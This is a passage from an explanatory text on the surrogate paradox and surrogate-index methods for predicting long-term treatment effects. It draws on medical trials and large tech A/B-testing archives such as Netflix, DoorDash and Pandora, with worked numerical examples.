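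If the company can tell hobbyists from professionals, it can analyze each group separately and will see the surrogate fall among professionals. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, point out that subgroup analysis would solve the problem in general if researchers had recorded every relevant difference between people. They add that researchers tend to use surrogates where they don't understand the mechanism well enough to record all those differences. This route explains CAST poorly, because the trial run had screened out patients whose irregular beats the drugs failed to suppress.

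### Why the standard criteria do not exclude it

Chen and colleagues examined three established definitions of a good surrogate and found that the paradox can occur under all of them.

The most demanding is the strong surrogate, which the statistician Steffen Lauritzen proposed in 2004. A surrogate is strong if the treatment affects the outcome only through it. This rules out effects that bypass the surrogate, but the 80/20 case above meets the definition and still ends in harm. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an example by Chen and colleagues that shows the same problem with probabilities, using anti-arrhythmia drugs. A hidden factor divides patients into two types, labelled A and B here. S is a regular heartbeat and Y is survival.

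| | Share of patients | Regular heartbeat without drug | Regular heartbeat with drug | Survival if irregular | Survival if regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| Type B | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat by 62.2 percentage points. A regular heartbeat raises survival by 30.1 points on average. Yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points, from 97.4% to 92.5%. Nearly all the improvement in heartbeat goes to type B patients, who would almost certainly have survived anyway. Type A patients die without a regular heartbeat, and the drug makes them less likely to have one.

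Yin and colleagues trace the problem to the unmeasured factor that influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Without it, the treatment's effect on the outcome would be the product of its effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome, so we could predict the size of that effect as well as its sign.

For a principal surrogate, a concept from Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin (2002), the treatment must make no difference to the outcome among people whose surrogate would be the same with or without the treatment. *Informed decision‐making* calls the underlying idea causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. The criterion places no limit on what happens to people whose surrogate does change, so it cannot fail in the 80/20 case, where everybody's surrogate changes. Yin and colleagues also cite counterexamples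 by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, including a surrogate that meets the criterion but is useless for prediction, and one that predicts well but does not meet it.

Prentice's criterion, which requires treatment and outcome to be independent once the surrogate is known, has a different weakness: it concerns whether a treatment has an effect, but not the direction of that effect. Suppose that in both the control and treatment groups, 80% of subscribers with at least one active day stay for a year, and none with zero active days do. In the control group, everyone has 5 active days. In the treatment group, 90% have 8, and the other 10% have none because the new design drives them away. The chance of staying depends only on active days, so Prentice's criterion holds exactly. Yet the treatment raises average active days from 5 to 7.2 and lowers retention from 80% to 72%.

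### Conditions that do exclude it

That last example suggests looking at more than the average of the surrogate. Hsiao and colleagues credit Wang and Taylor (2002) with three conditions that together are enough to prevent a paradox. The table lists these conditions and the data needed to check them. In it, μ₀(s) is the average outcome among control users whose surrogate equals s, and μ₁(s) is the same average in the treatment group.

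| Condition | In symbols | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome rises with the surrogate | μ₀(s) never falls as s rises | S and Y for users without the treatment |
| The treatment raises the surrogate's whole distribution | for every value s, at least as many treatment users as control users are above s | S in both groups of the new experiment |
| No harm remains at a fixed surrogate value | μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s) for every s | W, S and Y for the same people |

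To see why they are enough, split the treatment effect into two parts:

effect on Y = [average μ₀(S(1)) − average μ₀(S(0))] + average of [μ₁(S(1)) − μ₀(S(1))].

The first part is the change in the surrogate, converted into outcomes using the control group's relationship between the two. It cannot be negative if μ₀ rises with s and the treatment shifts the whole distribution of S upwards. The second part is the remaining difference in outcomes between treatment and control users with the same surrogate value. The last condition ensures that this part cannot be negative either.

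A surrogate index estimates the first part, provided the older records resemble the control group. The second part is the index's error, so a paradox occurs when the error is negative and larger in size than the positive estimate. In Chen and colleagues' example, an index fitted on patients without the drug would predict a 0.6-point gain in survival. The second part is −5.5 points, so the true effect is −4.9 points.

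That example violates only the last condition. Among patients whose heartbeat stays irregular, 97.2% survive without the drug and 9.8% with it, even though the drug affects these patients only through their heartbeat. Survival differs because the two groups contain different people. Without the drug, 99% of those with an irregular heartbeat are type B, while with the drug 90% are type A. "No harm at a fixed surrogate value" is therefore a stronger requirement than "no bypass", so it also guards against improvement in the wrong people.

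At the end of a two-week experiment, a company can check the surrogate's distribution directly. If it assumes comparability, it can also use its older records to check whether the outcome rises with the surrogate. It cannot check for remaining harm, for the same reason that it cannot test surrogacy.

Researchers with an earlier trial that recorded everything can test all the conditions there, and R-universe's *SurrogateParadoxTest* is free software for doing so. Hsiao and colleagues, who developed the tests, point out two difficulties. A violation doesn't show that a paradox is present, because a small remaining harm may be outweighed by a large gain through the surrogate. And passing the tests in the old trial protects the new one only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same in both, which they consider unlikely. (They go on to ask how different it would have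 to be for the sign to flip.)

Even the condition on the surrogate's distribution can be hard to defend. *Hard, harder, hardest* notes that assumptions of this type are most plausible when researchers compare a placebo with something that has few side effects, such as a vaccine, and less plausible when they compare two active treatments. Most A/B tests are closer to the second situation, since the control group keeps a working product that some people prefer. Analysts can at least find evidence against this condition in the experiment's own data, but they lose that chance if they report only averages.

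*Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) shows that under common models, including generalized linear models and the Cox model for survival times, the direction of the treatment's effect on the surrogate's distribution determines the direction of its effect on the outcome's distribution. This holds even with hidden common causes. But in their usual form, without interactions, these models assume that a variable affects everyone in the same direction, and the examples above depend on people who respond in opposite directions. For distributions in general, the paper gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition for avoiding the paradox.

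Yin and colleagues take another approach for a strong surrogate with two values, such as regular or irregular heartbeat. They ask how large the effect of S on Y has to be before the data exclude a paradox. Their answer is that it must exceed the smaller of two thresholds, one of which is

P(S = 0 in the treatment group) + P(S = 1 and Y = 1 in the control group).

In the anti-arrhythmia example, this threshold is 0.070 + 0.302 = 0.372, and the other is higher. The effect of a regular heartbeat on survival is only 0.301, so the criterion correctly does not rule out a paradox. If the effect had been 0.4 and the other data the same, a paradox would have been impossible. Yin and colleagues also prove that whenever the effect is below the threshold, some set of hidden facts fits the data and produces a paradox, so no other criterion using the same data could rule out a paradox in more cases.

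However, the calculation requires the causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome, not just their correlation. Medicine sometimes has decent evidence of such effects, for instance the effect of blood pressure on death from heart disease. This evidence is much harder to get for a measure like active days, because a company cannot give people an extra active day without changing something else about the product.

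### Harm behind a good average

Ma and colleagues describe an individual surrogate paradox, which can occur even when the treatment improves the outcome on average. In its simplest form, the treatment makes no one's surrogate worse and a better surrogate makes no one's outcome worse, yet the treatment still makes the outcome worse for some people.

Their example is the blood thinner warfarin, with stroke prevention as the surrogate and survival as the outcome. Warfarin is very effective at preventing strokes in people with a common heart rhythm disorder, and avoiding a stroke improves anyone's chance of survival. But it also causes serious bleeding in some patients, and some of them die of it.

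More generally, if the treatment worsens the surrogate for at most a share c₁ of people, and a higher surrogate worsens the outcome for at most a share c₂, one would expect the treatment to harm at most a share c₁ + c₂. Ma and colleagues say the paradox is present when the treatment harms a larger share than that.

They construct a case in which both shares are zero and the treatment helps 26.5% of people and harms 23.5%, which raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. The case also satisfies Prentice's criterion, since both groups have the same rate of good outcomes at each surrogate value, 50% at the lower value and 75% at the higher. The rates match because the people the treatment harms and the people it helps balance out in each comparison.

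Of the criteria Ma and colleagues examined, only the strong surrogate criterion, applied to a binary surrogate, rules out the individual paradox without further assumptions. If the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, the surrogate must have changed for anyone the treatment harms. Either it got worse, which happens to at most a fraction c₁ of people, or it improved and the improvement harmed them, which is true of at most a fraction c₂.

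The argument fails when the surrogate has three or more values, because different changes can harm different people. Suppose it can be 0, 1 or 2. One tenth of people do badly only at 1, and another tenth do well only at 1. Any single increase, such as from 0 to 1, harms at most a tenth of the population. But a treatment that moves the first tenth from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2 harms a fifth. Most product metrics, such as active days or tasks completed, have many more than three values.

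Waiting for the outcome doesn't fully solve this problem either. Even a perfect long-run experiment can only put limits on the number of people a treatment harms, because nobody can see how the same person would have fared in the other group. In the invented experiment with the AI assistant that acts without asking, severe losses rose from 20 to 40 per million users a year. The feature might have caused 20 losses and prevented none, or caused 40 and prevented the 20 that would otherwise have happened. The totals would be the same either way, and the average user would still get more work done.

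## How large the error can be and what corrections exist

Athey and colleagues derived formulas for the error of a surrogate index when surrogacy or comparability fails. They use the surrogate score, ρ(S), which is the probability that a person with surrogate values S was in the treatment group. For an experiment with two equal groups, and leaving out user characteristics to keep the notation short, the formulas add up to

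true effect − estimated effect = average of D(S) × 4ρ(S)[1 − ρ(S)] + average of G(S) × 4[ρ(S) − ½].

D(S) is the difference in average outcome between treatment and control users who have the same surrogate values, and it is zero if surrogacy holds. G(S) is the difference in average outcome between people in the experiment and people in the older records who have the same surrogate values, and it is zero if comparability holds.

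### When each failure matters

The weight on D(S) is 1 where treatment and control users are equally common, and it falls towards 0 where nearly everyone belongs to one group. Most product changes shift behaviour only slightly, so the weight stays close to 1. In the subscription example, the feature adds half an active day and 0.4 reversals. These shifts are small compared with the differences between subscribers, so the average weight is about 0.99. Almost all of the 0.7-point loss from mistakes in month five would therefore end up as error.

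A treatment that changes the surrogates drastically brings this weight close to zero, but that doesn't make the index safer. If hardly any control users have the same surrogate values as the treatment users, the prediction for treatment users depends only on the older records, and the harm appears in G instead of D. If the older records resemble the control group and the treatment does the same harm at every surrogate value, the two terms add up to exactly that harm, whatever the surrogate score.

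The weight on G(S) is positive for surrogate values that are more common in the treatment group, negative for those more common in the control group, and zero on average, so a uniform gap cancels out, as it probably did in GAIN. But suppose a cheaper competitor appears, and each active day is now worth 2 points of retention instead of the 3 in the older records. The extra half day is then worth 1.0 point instead of 1.5, and the feature's true effect is 0.2 points instead of 0.7.

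Athey and colleagues note that a failure of comparability causes little error when the treatment hardly affects the surrogates. But the estimated effect is usually small then too, so the error can still be a large share of it.

### Bounds without the assumptions

Without surrogacy, the data determine the average outcome at each surrogate value for treatment and control users combined, but not the average in each group. An average profit of $100 per customer could mean $100 in both groups, or $1,100 in one and −$900 in the other. Athey and colleagues prove that when the outcome can take any value, any treatment effect, however large, is consistent with the data. The same is true without comparability.

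A yes-or-no outcome limits how far the two groups can differ. If 68% of subscribers with ten active days and one reversal stay, and half of them are in each group, the largest possible difference is 100% staying in one group and 36% in the other. The same reasoning for everyone in the subscription example allows an effect of nearly 80 percentage points in either direction.

The bounds were also wide in GAIN, where the programme raised employment by 6.4 points. With six quarters of surrogates, the effect could lie between −18.6 and +12.4 points if surrogacy is not assumed, and between −7.6 and +19.4 points if comparability is not assumed. Both ranges include substantial harm, so the index's accurate estimate of 6.1 points depended on both assumptions.

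Analysts can get narrower bounds if they specify how badly an assumption might fail. Let c be the largest plausible size of D, or of G. The table applies the resulting bounds to the subscription example, using the standard deviations given earlier.

| Assumption that fails | Largest possible error | Gap that could cancel the predicted gain of 0.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | 0.99c | 0.7 points |
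| Comparability | 0.17c | 4 points |

The comparability figure also occurs only in the worst case, when retention is below the old level wherever treatment users are more common and above it wherever control users are more common. So for a small product change, a modest bypass is the greater danger. Choosing c is difficult because the experiment contains no information about it.

### Letting the old relationship drift

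Hsiao and colleagues approach the same problem by simulation. They assume an earlier study recorded both the surrogate and the outcome, while a new study recorded only the surrogate. They use the earlier study to estimate a curve for each group that gives the average outcome at each surrogate value. They then randomly vary both curves, apply them to the surrogate values in the new study, and calculate the treatment effect that would result. Repeating this 500 times gives a distribution of possible effects.

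The "resilience probability" is the share of these effects that are harmful, so a low value is good despite the name. The "resilience bound" is a low percentile of the distribution, here the 10th. If the bound is positive, at least 90% of the simulated effects are beneficial.

Hsiao and colleagues tried the method on two HIV trials that compared three-drug treatment with two-drug treatment. The surrogate was the change over 24 weeks in the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The earlier trial had 830 patients with both measurements, and the new one had 352 with CD4 counts only. They used three mathematical families to generate the varied curves.

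| Family of curves | Resilience probability | Resilience bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (smooth random curves) | 0.014 | 0.41 |
| Polynomials | 0.036 | 0.31 |
| Fourier series (sums of waves) | 0.144 | −0.18 |

The estimated risk of harm is ten times as high in the last row as in the first, even though the patients are the same. Hsiao and colleagues attribute this to the Fourier curves' rapid oscillations. But they also let those curves vary more, by giving the random coefficients variances five to ten times those in the polynomial version. If the simulated effects are roughly normally distributed, as the method implies, the table's figures correspond to an average effect of around 1 in all three cases, with standard deviations of about 0.45, 0.6 and 0.84. The estimates therefore differ almost entirely because of different assumptions about how much the relationship might have changed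 between trials.

The researchers have to choose the amount of drift themselves, because they cannot tell from a single earlier study how much such relationships vary. To make the choice explicit, Hsiao and colleagues also report a "resilience set" of all the settings under which the bound stays positive. Readers can then judge whether a realistic amount of drift falls inside it.

### Learning the drift from several trials

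With many earlier trials, analysts can measure how reliably effects on the surrogate have predicted effects on the outcome. The surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse introduced in 2006, is the smallest effect on the surrogate that allows a confident prediction of benefit. Suppose that in a company's past experiments, retention rose by 2 points for each active day a feature added, and that 95% of experiments fell within 0.8 points of this line. A new feature would need to add at least 0.4 active days for the prediction interval to exclude harm. The feature in the subscription example adds 0.5, so it would pass. This threshold protects the company only if the new feature resembles the old ones.

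Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, use several trials to estimate how much the curves vary, so researchers don't have to choose that amount themselves. In simulations, they compared their method with an older one that assumes normal distributions and straight-line relationships. In one setting, the true probability of a paradox was 0.77 and the new method's average estimate was 0.76. In another, both were 0.08. The older method gave about 0.37 in both settings, although Hsiao and Parast point out that the simulations did not meet its assumptions.

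The test on real data was less conclusive. Hsiao and Parast used a schizophrenia trial that compared the drugs risperidone and haloperidol, and treated the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study. The surrogate was an 18-item symptom scale and the outcome was a 30-item one. They held out two psychiatrists and predicted their results from the other 26. The estimated probability of a paradox was 0.15 for the psychiatrist whose treated patients did better than the control group on the short scale but worse on the long one, and 0.02 for the psychiatrist whose treated patients did better on both.

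Hsiao and Parast conclude that the method can tell the two situations apart, but the standard errors were 0.35 and 0.31, far larger than the difference between the estimates. The reversal may also have been due to chance, since the psychiatrists in the analysis could have as few as six patients in each group.

### Preparing for the worst case

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap in the data, which is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. The method looks for a multiplier β that makes β × (effect on a patient's surrogate) as close as possible to the effect on that patient's outcome. How well any β works depends on how patients' results with the treatment relate to their results without it, and the data don't determine that relationship.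 The method therefore scores each β by its performance under the least favourable relationship within set limits, and picks the β with the best score. Setting β to zero, which ignores the surrogate, always scores zero, so the method does this when no other β scores higher.

Liu and colleagues applied this to kidney disease. The surrogate was the change in filtration rate (how fast the kidneys filter blood) after 18 months, and the outcome was the change after two years. They learned β from each of three trials and used it to predict the treatment effect in a fourth, where the actual effect was 1.7 with a standard error of 0.7. The table compares their predictions with those of a standard method, which assumes that a patient's results with and without treatment are unrelated. Standard errors are in brackets.

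| Earlier trial | Patients | Surrogacy measure (0 = no guaranteed value) | Robust prediction | Standard prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | 584 | 0.28 | 2.3 (2.7) | 2.3 (9.2) |
| DAPA-CKD | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.2 (0.7) | 1.5 (1.5) |
| ALTITUDE | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.0 (2.2) | 3.9 (8.4) |

For the largest trial, the standard method predicted more than twice the actual effect, while the robust method set β almost to zero. The robust method's prediction of 0.0 means that the surrogate offered no dependable information, not that the treatment had no effect. This happened even though the surrogate was the same measurement as the outcome, taken six months earlier. Differences between the treatments probably contributed, since two of the four trials tested diets and two tested drugs. The method adjusts for differences between patient populations but not for differences between treatments.

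Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not by itself exclude the surrogate paradox. It ensures that the product of each person's effects on the adjusted surrogate and on the outcome is positive on average, so large effects count most. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1 for 90% of people, and raises both by 5 for the other 10%. The average product is +1.6 and the average effect on the surrogate is +1.4, but the average outcome falls by 0.4.

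### Correcting for hidden common causes

Sensitivity analysis shows how far off an estimate might be. Other methods try to remove the error, at the price of new assumptions.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) addresses a hidden cause that affects both the surrogates and the outcome, as free time might affect both active days and retention. The method needs two separate indicators of the hidden cause. For free time, these could be survey questions about weekly working hours and hours of television. The older records must contain both indicators, and the experiment must contain one.

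Adding the indicators to the regression removes only part of the bias, because each is a noisy measure of free time. In the simplest version of the proximal method, analysts first use television hours and the surrogates to predict working hours in the older records. They then regress retention on the surrogates and these predicted working hours, which corrects for the noise. Finally, they apply the equation to the people in the experiment and compare the groups as usual.

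Hung and Chen tested this on data from a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants at random, hid the long-term outcome in one half and the treatment in the other, and used employment and earnings in years two and three to predict the outcome in year four. The indicators were whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language.

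| Estimated effect in year four (standard error) | Weekly earnings | Share of weeks employed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison in the trial | $15.30 (5.49) | 2.9 points (1.1) |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 (3.70) | 0.8 points (0.7) |
| Standard index with indicators added | $7.30 (3.69) | 0.8 points (0.7) |
| Proximal index | $16.43 (7.92) | 3.5 points (2.0) |

The proximal estimates are much closer to the trial's, but their standard errors are more than twice the standard index's and larger than the direct comparison's, so some of the agreement could be luck. The method also assumes that one indicator, here first language, is linked to the outcome only through the surrogates, the recorded characteristics and the hidden cause. This assumption is debatable for earnings, since employers may pay more for fluent English.

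Companies that run many experiments can also use past experiments as instruments, meaning sources of random variation in the surrogates. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, a paper by Netflix researchers, takes this approach. Random assignment gives the treatment and control groups the same amount of free time on average. If past features that added one active day raised retention by 1 point, then 1 point is a better estimate of the causal effect of an extra active day than the 3 points found by comparing more and less active people.

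Chance differences between groups can bring the bias back. Even if a feature does nothing, one group will have slightly more people with free time by chance, and that group will have both more active days and higher retention. If these chance differences are as large as the features' real effects on active days, a simple regression across experiments gives 2 points, halfway between 1 and 3. To avoid this, the Netflix researchers split each experiment's users into two halves and combine the averages from one half with those from the other. The halves contain different people, so their chance differences are unrelated and average out over many experiments.

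This approach requires a large archive of experiments with long-term outcomes. It also requires an active day to have the same average effect on the long-term outcome for users whose activity a new feature changes as for those whose activity past features changed. This holds in the researchers' example of a model where the hidden cause's effect on the outcome simply adds to the surrogate's. It fails in the example of hobbyists and professionals, where use affects renewals in only one group.

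Neither correction handles an effect that bypasses the surrogates and doesn't show up in the short-term data. Hung and Chen explicitly assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates. The Netflix researchers can allow for some bypassing effects by using part of the short-term data to detect them, but only if those data reflect the effects in enough detail.

### Treatments that stay switched on

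A surrogate index predicts later outcomes from users' behaviour on day 14. If the feature stays on, it keeps changing their behaviour after that, and the index doesn't account for those further changes.

Suppose that 99.0% of a product's users continue from each week to the next, and that a new feature lowers this to 98.8%. After two weeks, 98.0% of the control group and 97.6% of the treatment group remain. An index based on older records would apply the 99.0% weekly rate to both groups from then on, and would predict a loss of 0.24 points after a year. But if the feature keeps having the same effect, 59.3% of the control group and 53.4% of the treatment group will remain, a loss of 5.9 points. The index would have the right sign but miss about 96% of the harm.

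Longitudinal surrogate models address this by estimating how users' behaviour in one period leads to their behaviour in the next, separately for the treatment and control groups. Analysts then chain these estimates up to the date they care about. In the example, they would apply 98.8% to the treatment group for all 52 weeks and get the correct answer. Huang and colleagues developed such a framework for long-term treatments, tested it on two WeChat experiments with millions of users each, and found that it outperformed existing methods.

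However, analysts who use chaining have to assume that the steps they observed will keep repeating. That is a strong assumption after two weeks, when some users are still trying a feature because it is new. Chaining also magnifies sampling error. With 10,000 users per group, the weekly difference in the example would have a standard error of about 0.1 points, which grows to about 2.8 points over a year. Chaining also doesn't help with mistakes that begin in month five, because the observed steps contain no information about them.

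## Surrogates learned from past experiments, and how well they have predicted

A company that keeps its control groups for months builds up an archive of finished experiments, each with a short-term and a long-term effect. Analysts can learn from these pairs instead of from older records of individual users. They plot each experiment as a point, with the short-term effect on the horizontal axis and the long-term effect on the vertical, and fit a line through the points. When a new two-week experiment ends, they use the line to predict its long-term effect.

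Suppose features that added 0.1 active days usually raised 12-month retention by 0.1 points. A new feature that adds 0.3 active days should then raise it by about 0.3 points. Analysts who predict this way assume that the new feature resembles the old ones, including in any harm that active days don't capture, but they don't need to assume surrogacy. If past features did such harm, for example by annoying people, it lowered their measured effects on retention, so the slope estimated from them already includes it.

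*Many Hands Make Light Work* tests a version of this on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using the daily treatment effects from days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55. For each new experiment, the method finds past ones whose effects followed a similar course, even if they were larger or smaller, and fits the line only to those. For example, it matches a feature whose benefit is fading with earlier features whose benefits faded. In a test that took the experiments in chronological order, the paper reports clearly smaller errors than two surrogates fitted to the groups' average outcomes. One likely reason is that treatment effects were steadier than outcomes, since whatever makes a day busy or quiet affects both groups and cancels out in the difference between them. The comparison did not include an index fitted to individual users' data.

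Participants in the 2026 industry workshop preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from older records, but many of their companies had too few long-run experiments to learn them. An index with ten surrogates needs at least ten such experiments, and usually many more. Sigerson and colleagues also report that a surrogate learned from experiments on notifications can mislead when analysts apply it to a ranking algorithm. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome when a team targets the surrogate itself, for example by sending notifications every seven days.

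### Why placebo experiments seem to confirm a surrogate

Chance differences between groups can make a surrogate correlate with the outcome even when a feature has no effect. On a graph of many placebo experiments, in which both groups get the same product, the points slope upwards as if active days raised retention. Analysts can check this on their own data by randomly splitting the users of past experiments into two new groups.

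Real experiments contain the same noise on top of real effects. Let x and y be the true short-term and long-term effects of a treatment, and e and u the sampling errors in their estimates. A line fitted through the estimates has

slope = [Cov(x, y) + Cov(e, u)] / [Var(x) + Var(e)].

Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Analysts want Cov(x, y) / Var(x), but they get a weighted average of that ratio and the slope among placebo experiments, which is the difference in retention between more and less active people.

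In an earlier example, an extra active day raised retention by 1 point, but people who differed by one active day differed in retention by 3 points. Suppose the true effects of the company's features on active days have a standard deviation of 0.02, and active days have a standard deviation of 4 across people, as before.

| Users per group | Share of variation in measured short-term effects that is real | Slope of the fitted line |
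|---|---|---|
| Any number, placebo only | 0% | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 80,000 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 800,000 | 91% | 1.2 |

With 80,000 users per group, the line predicts twice the true effect. Adding more experiments of that size makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bias persists because each new experiment brings the same proportion of noise. Larger experiments would reduce the bias, but they take users away from other tests.

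The previous chapter mentioned one remedy, which is to split each experiment's users at random into halves A and B. The corrected slope is

average of (x̂ from A × ŷ from B) / average of (x̂ from A × x̂ from B),

where x̂ and ŷ are the estimated effects, measured from their averages across experiments. The denominator also combines both halves, because squaring a single noisy estimate would count the noise as real variation. A company only has to store the averages for each half, which makes the method cheap to run on a large archive.

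Analysts can also estimate the noise from user-level data and subtract it. With 80,000 users per group, the covariance of the estimates is 0.0016, of which noise contributes 0.0012. The variance of the short-term estimates is 0.0008, of which noise contributes 0.0004. The corrected slope is (0.0016 − 0.0012) / (0.0008 − 0.0004) = 1, the true value. When real effects are very small, both differences are close to zero and the ratio becomes erratic.

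### Ranking proxies and blending them with the outcome

Companies also use their archives to choose among proxies, and correcting for shared noise can make that choice less reliable. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two proxies. The true effects on proxy A have a covariance of 1.0 with the true effects on the outcome, against 0.8 for proxy B, so A is better. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A's observed covariance and 0.4 to B's, making them 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise gives the right values but shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same. The company would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably as before.

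In simulations based on 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando, analysts who made no correction would put two proxies in the right order 82% of the time. A mild correction that left the shared noise in place raised this to 85%, and the most aggressive correction lowered it to 64%. The outcome at Zalando was exceptionally noisy, and only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects was real. Tests on held-out experiments agreed with the simulations overall, although no single difference was statistically significant.

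The result depends on proxies with more shared noise also being better proxies. At Zalando they tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The opposite might hold for clickbait. People who click more also buy more, but a misleading headline raises clicks and lowers purchases, so shared noise would favour the wrong proxy. Provenzano recommends that companies check their own archives before deciding how much to correct for shared noise. A company still needs to remove the noise when it uses its chosen proxy to predict the size of an effect.

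Sometimes an experiment does measure the outcome, but too imprecisely to be of much use. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes judging such experiments by a weighted average:

a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the outcome).

The best weight a depends on how closely the two effects have agreed in the past and on the size of the experiment. Chou estimated it from 15 tests at Netflix, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, all the weight went to clicks. At 5 million the split was 52% clicks and 48% plays, and at 25 million it was about 90% plays. Shared noise was a minor problem in tests this large, and a line fitted with split halves was close to one fitted without splitting.

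When a company tests only the proxy, a larger experiment can raise the chance of passing a feature that does nothing for the outcome, because it detects smaller effects on the proxy. In one of Chou's simulated settings, the true effects on proxy and outcome have a correlation of 0.8. A feature with no effect on the outcome would then pass a proxy-only test about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. Blending the proxy with the outcome reduces this risk, but only if the outcome can be measured during the experiment, and 12-month retention can't be measured until the year is over.

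### Netflix's 63-day comparison

The largest published check of a surrogate index on a digital product comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests of recommendation algorithms with 1,098 arms (versions compared with a control group). For each arm, they compared the actual effect over 63 days with a prediction based on the first 14 days. They used autosurrogates, which are short-term versions of the long-term metric, in this case its daily values. They estimated the weights on these values from individual users, either the same people before the test or people in a similar test, rather than by fitting a line across past experiments.

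Launch decisions based on the prediction matched those based on the 63-day result about 95% of the time. Of the arms that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significantly positive 63-day effect (precision). Of all the arms with such an effect, 65% would have been launched based on the index (recall). These percentages imply roughly the following counts.

| | 63-day result says launch | 63-day result says don't launch |
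|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 68 | 18 |
| Index says don't launch | 37 | 975 |

Only about one arm in ten should have been launched, so a rule that never launched anything would have agreed with the 63-day result about 90% of the time. Precision and recall are therefore more informative than the 95% agreement rate.

None of the roughly 18 mistaken launches had a significantly negative 63-day effect. That is reassuring for this kind of product change, but finding no significantly negative effects among all 86 launches is still compatible with a true rate of about 3.5%. This figure assumes that the arms are independent, and arms in the same test are not quite independent. The differences between predicted and actual effects averaged about zero, but very large differences were more common than in a normal distribution.

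The test was also easier than it sounds because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so the index already used data from 22% of the period it was predicting. Suppose a feature raises viewing by 1% for 14 days and then lowers it by 0.2% for the other 49. The 63-day average is still up by 0.07%, so the comparison shows no reversal even though the feature has been reducing viewing since day 15. The average would turn negative only if the later daily loss exceeded 29% of the early daily gain.

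Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile even though they miss some successes. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find the same gains, but two-week tests could raise its testing capacity by up to 300%. Zhang and colleagues count the good features missed in each test and assume that the supply of good ideas doesn't run out, but they don't account for any harm that begins after day 63.

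Most participants in the 2026 workshop found autosurrogates hard to beat, although they mainly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term outcome, not by whether it predicted the size of the effect. They also listed cases where autosurrogates do badly. Some metrics, such as the share of users active in a month, can't be measured after two weeks. Other outcomes, such as travel bookings, happen too rarely. Short-term revenue may come at the expense of engagement, and new products or radical changes to old ones may behave unlike anything before. An AI assistant that starts to act without asking would probably belong in the last group.

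### Results outside Netflix

Surrogate indices did less well in nine long-run randomised trials in development economics. On average, their estimates were 0.05 standard deviations below the actual long-term effects, whichever prediction method analysts used. Missing surrogates were one suspected cause of this bias. The estimates were more precise than those from the actual outcomes, with standard errors about half the size. A model that predicted outcomes well in the older data was not less biased, so a company can't judge its index by predictive accuracy alone.

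If missing surrogates pull estimates towards zero, they would make a harmful treatment look less harmful, so the error is not safe in the way that underestimating a benefit may be.

The subscriber study described earlier took place at *The Boston Globe*, which offered some digital subscribers a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers used the index to decide who should get a discount, then compared that policy with one learned from actual long-term revenue. The two policies performed about equally well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* concludes that relying on the index did not cause large losses, but Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison had low statistical power.

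### Pandora: the right sign but a third of the size

Between June 2014 and April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising and kept them there for 21 months. This gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to watch an effect develop. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed data on almost 35 million people. The group with the most advertising heard about 5.0 advertisements an hour, against 2.7 in the group with the least.

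For every 1% increase in advertising, listening fell by about 0.02% at first and 0.07% by the end of the experiment. The effect grew for a year and mostly stabilized after 12 to 15 months. Listeners seldom cut a session short in response. About 40% of the final loss came from people who had stopped listening entirely by the last month, and another 42% came from people who listened on fewer days.

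A one-month experiment would have shown the right sign but only about a third of the long-run effect. Such an underestimate can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose extra advertising earns a company $2 million, and each 1% of listening is worth $1 million. If listening falls by 1% in the first month, the change looks profitable, but if the drop grows to 3%, the company is worse off.

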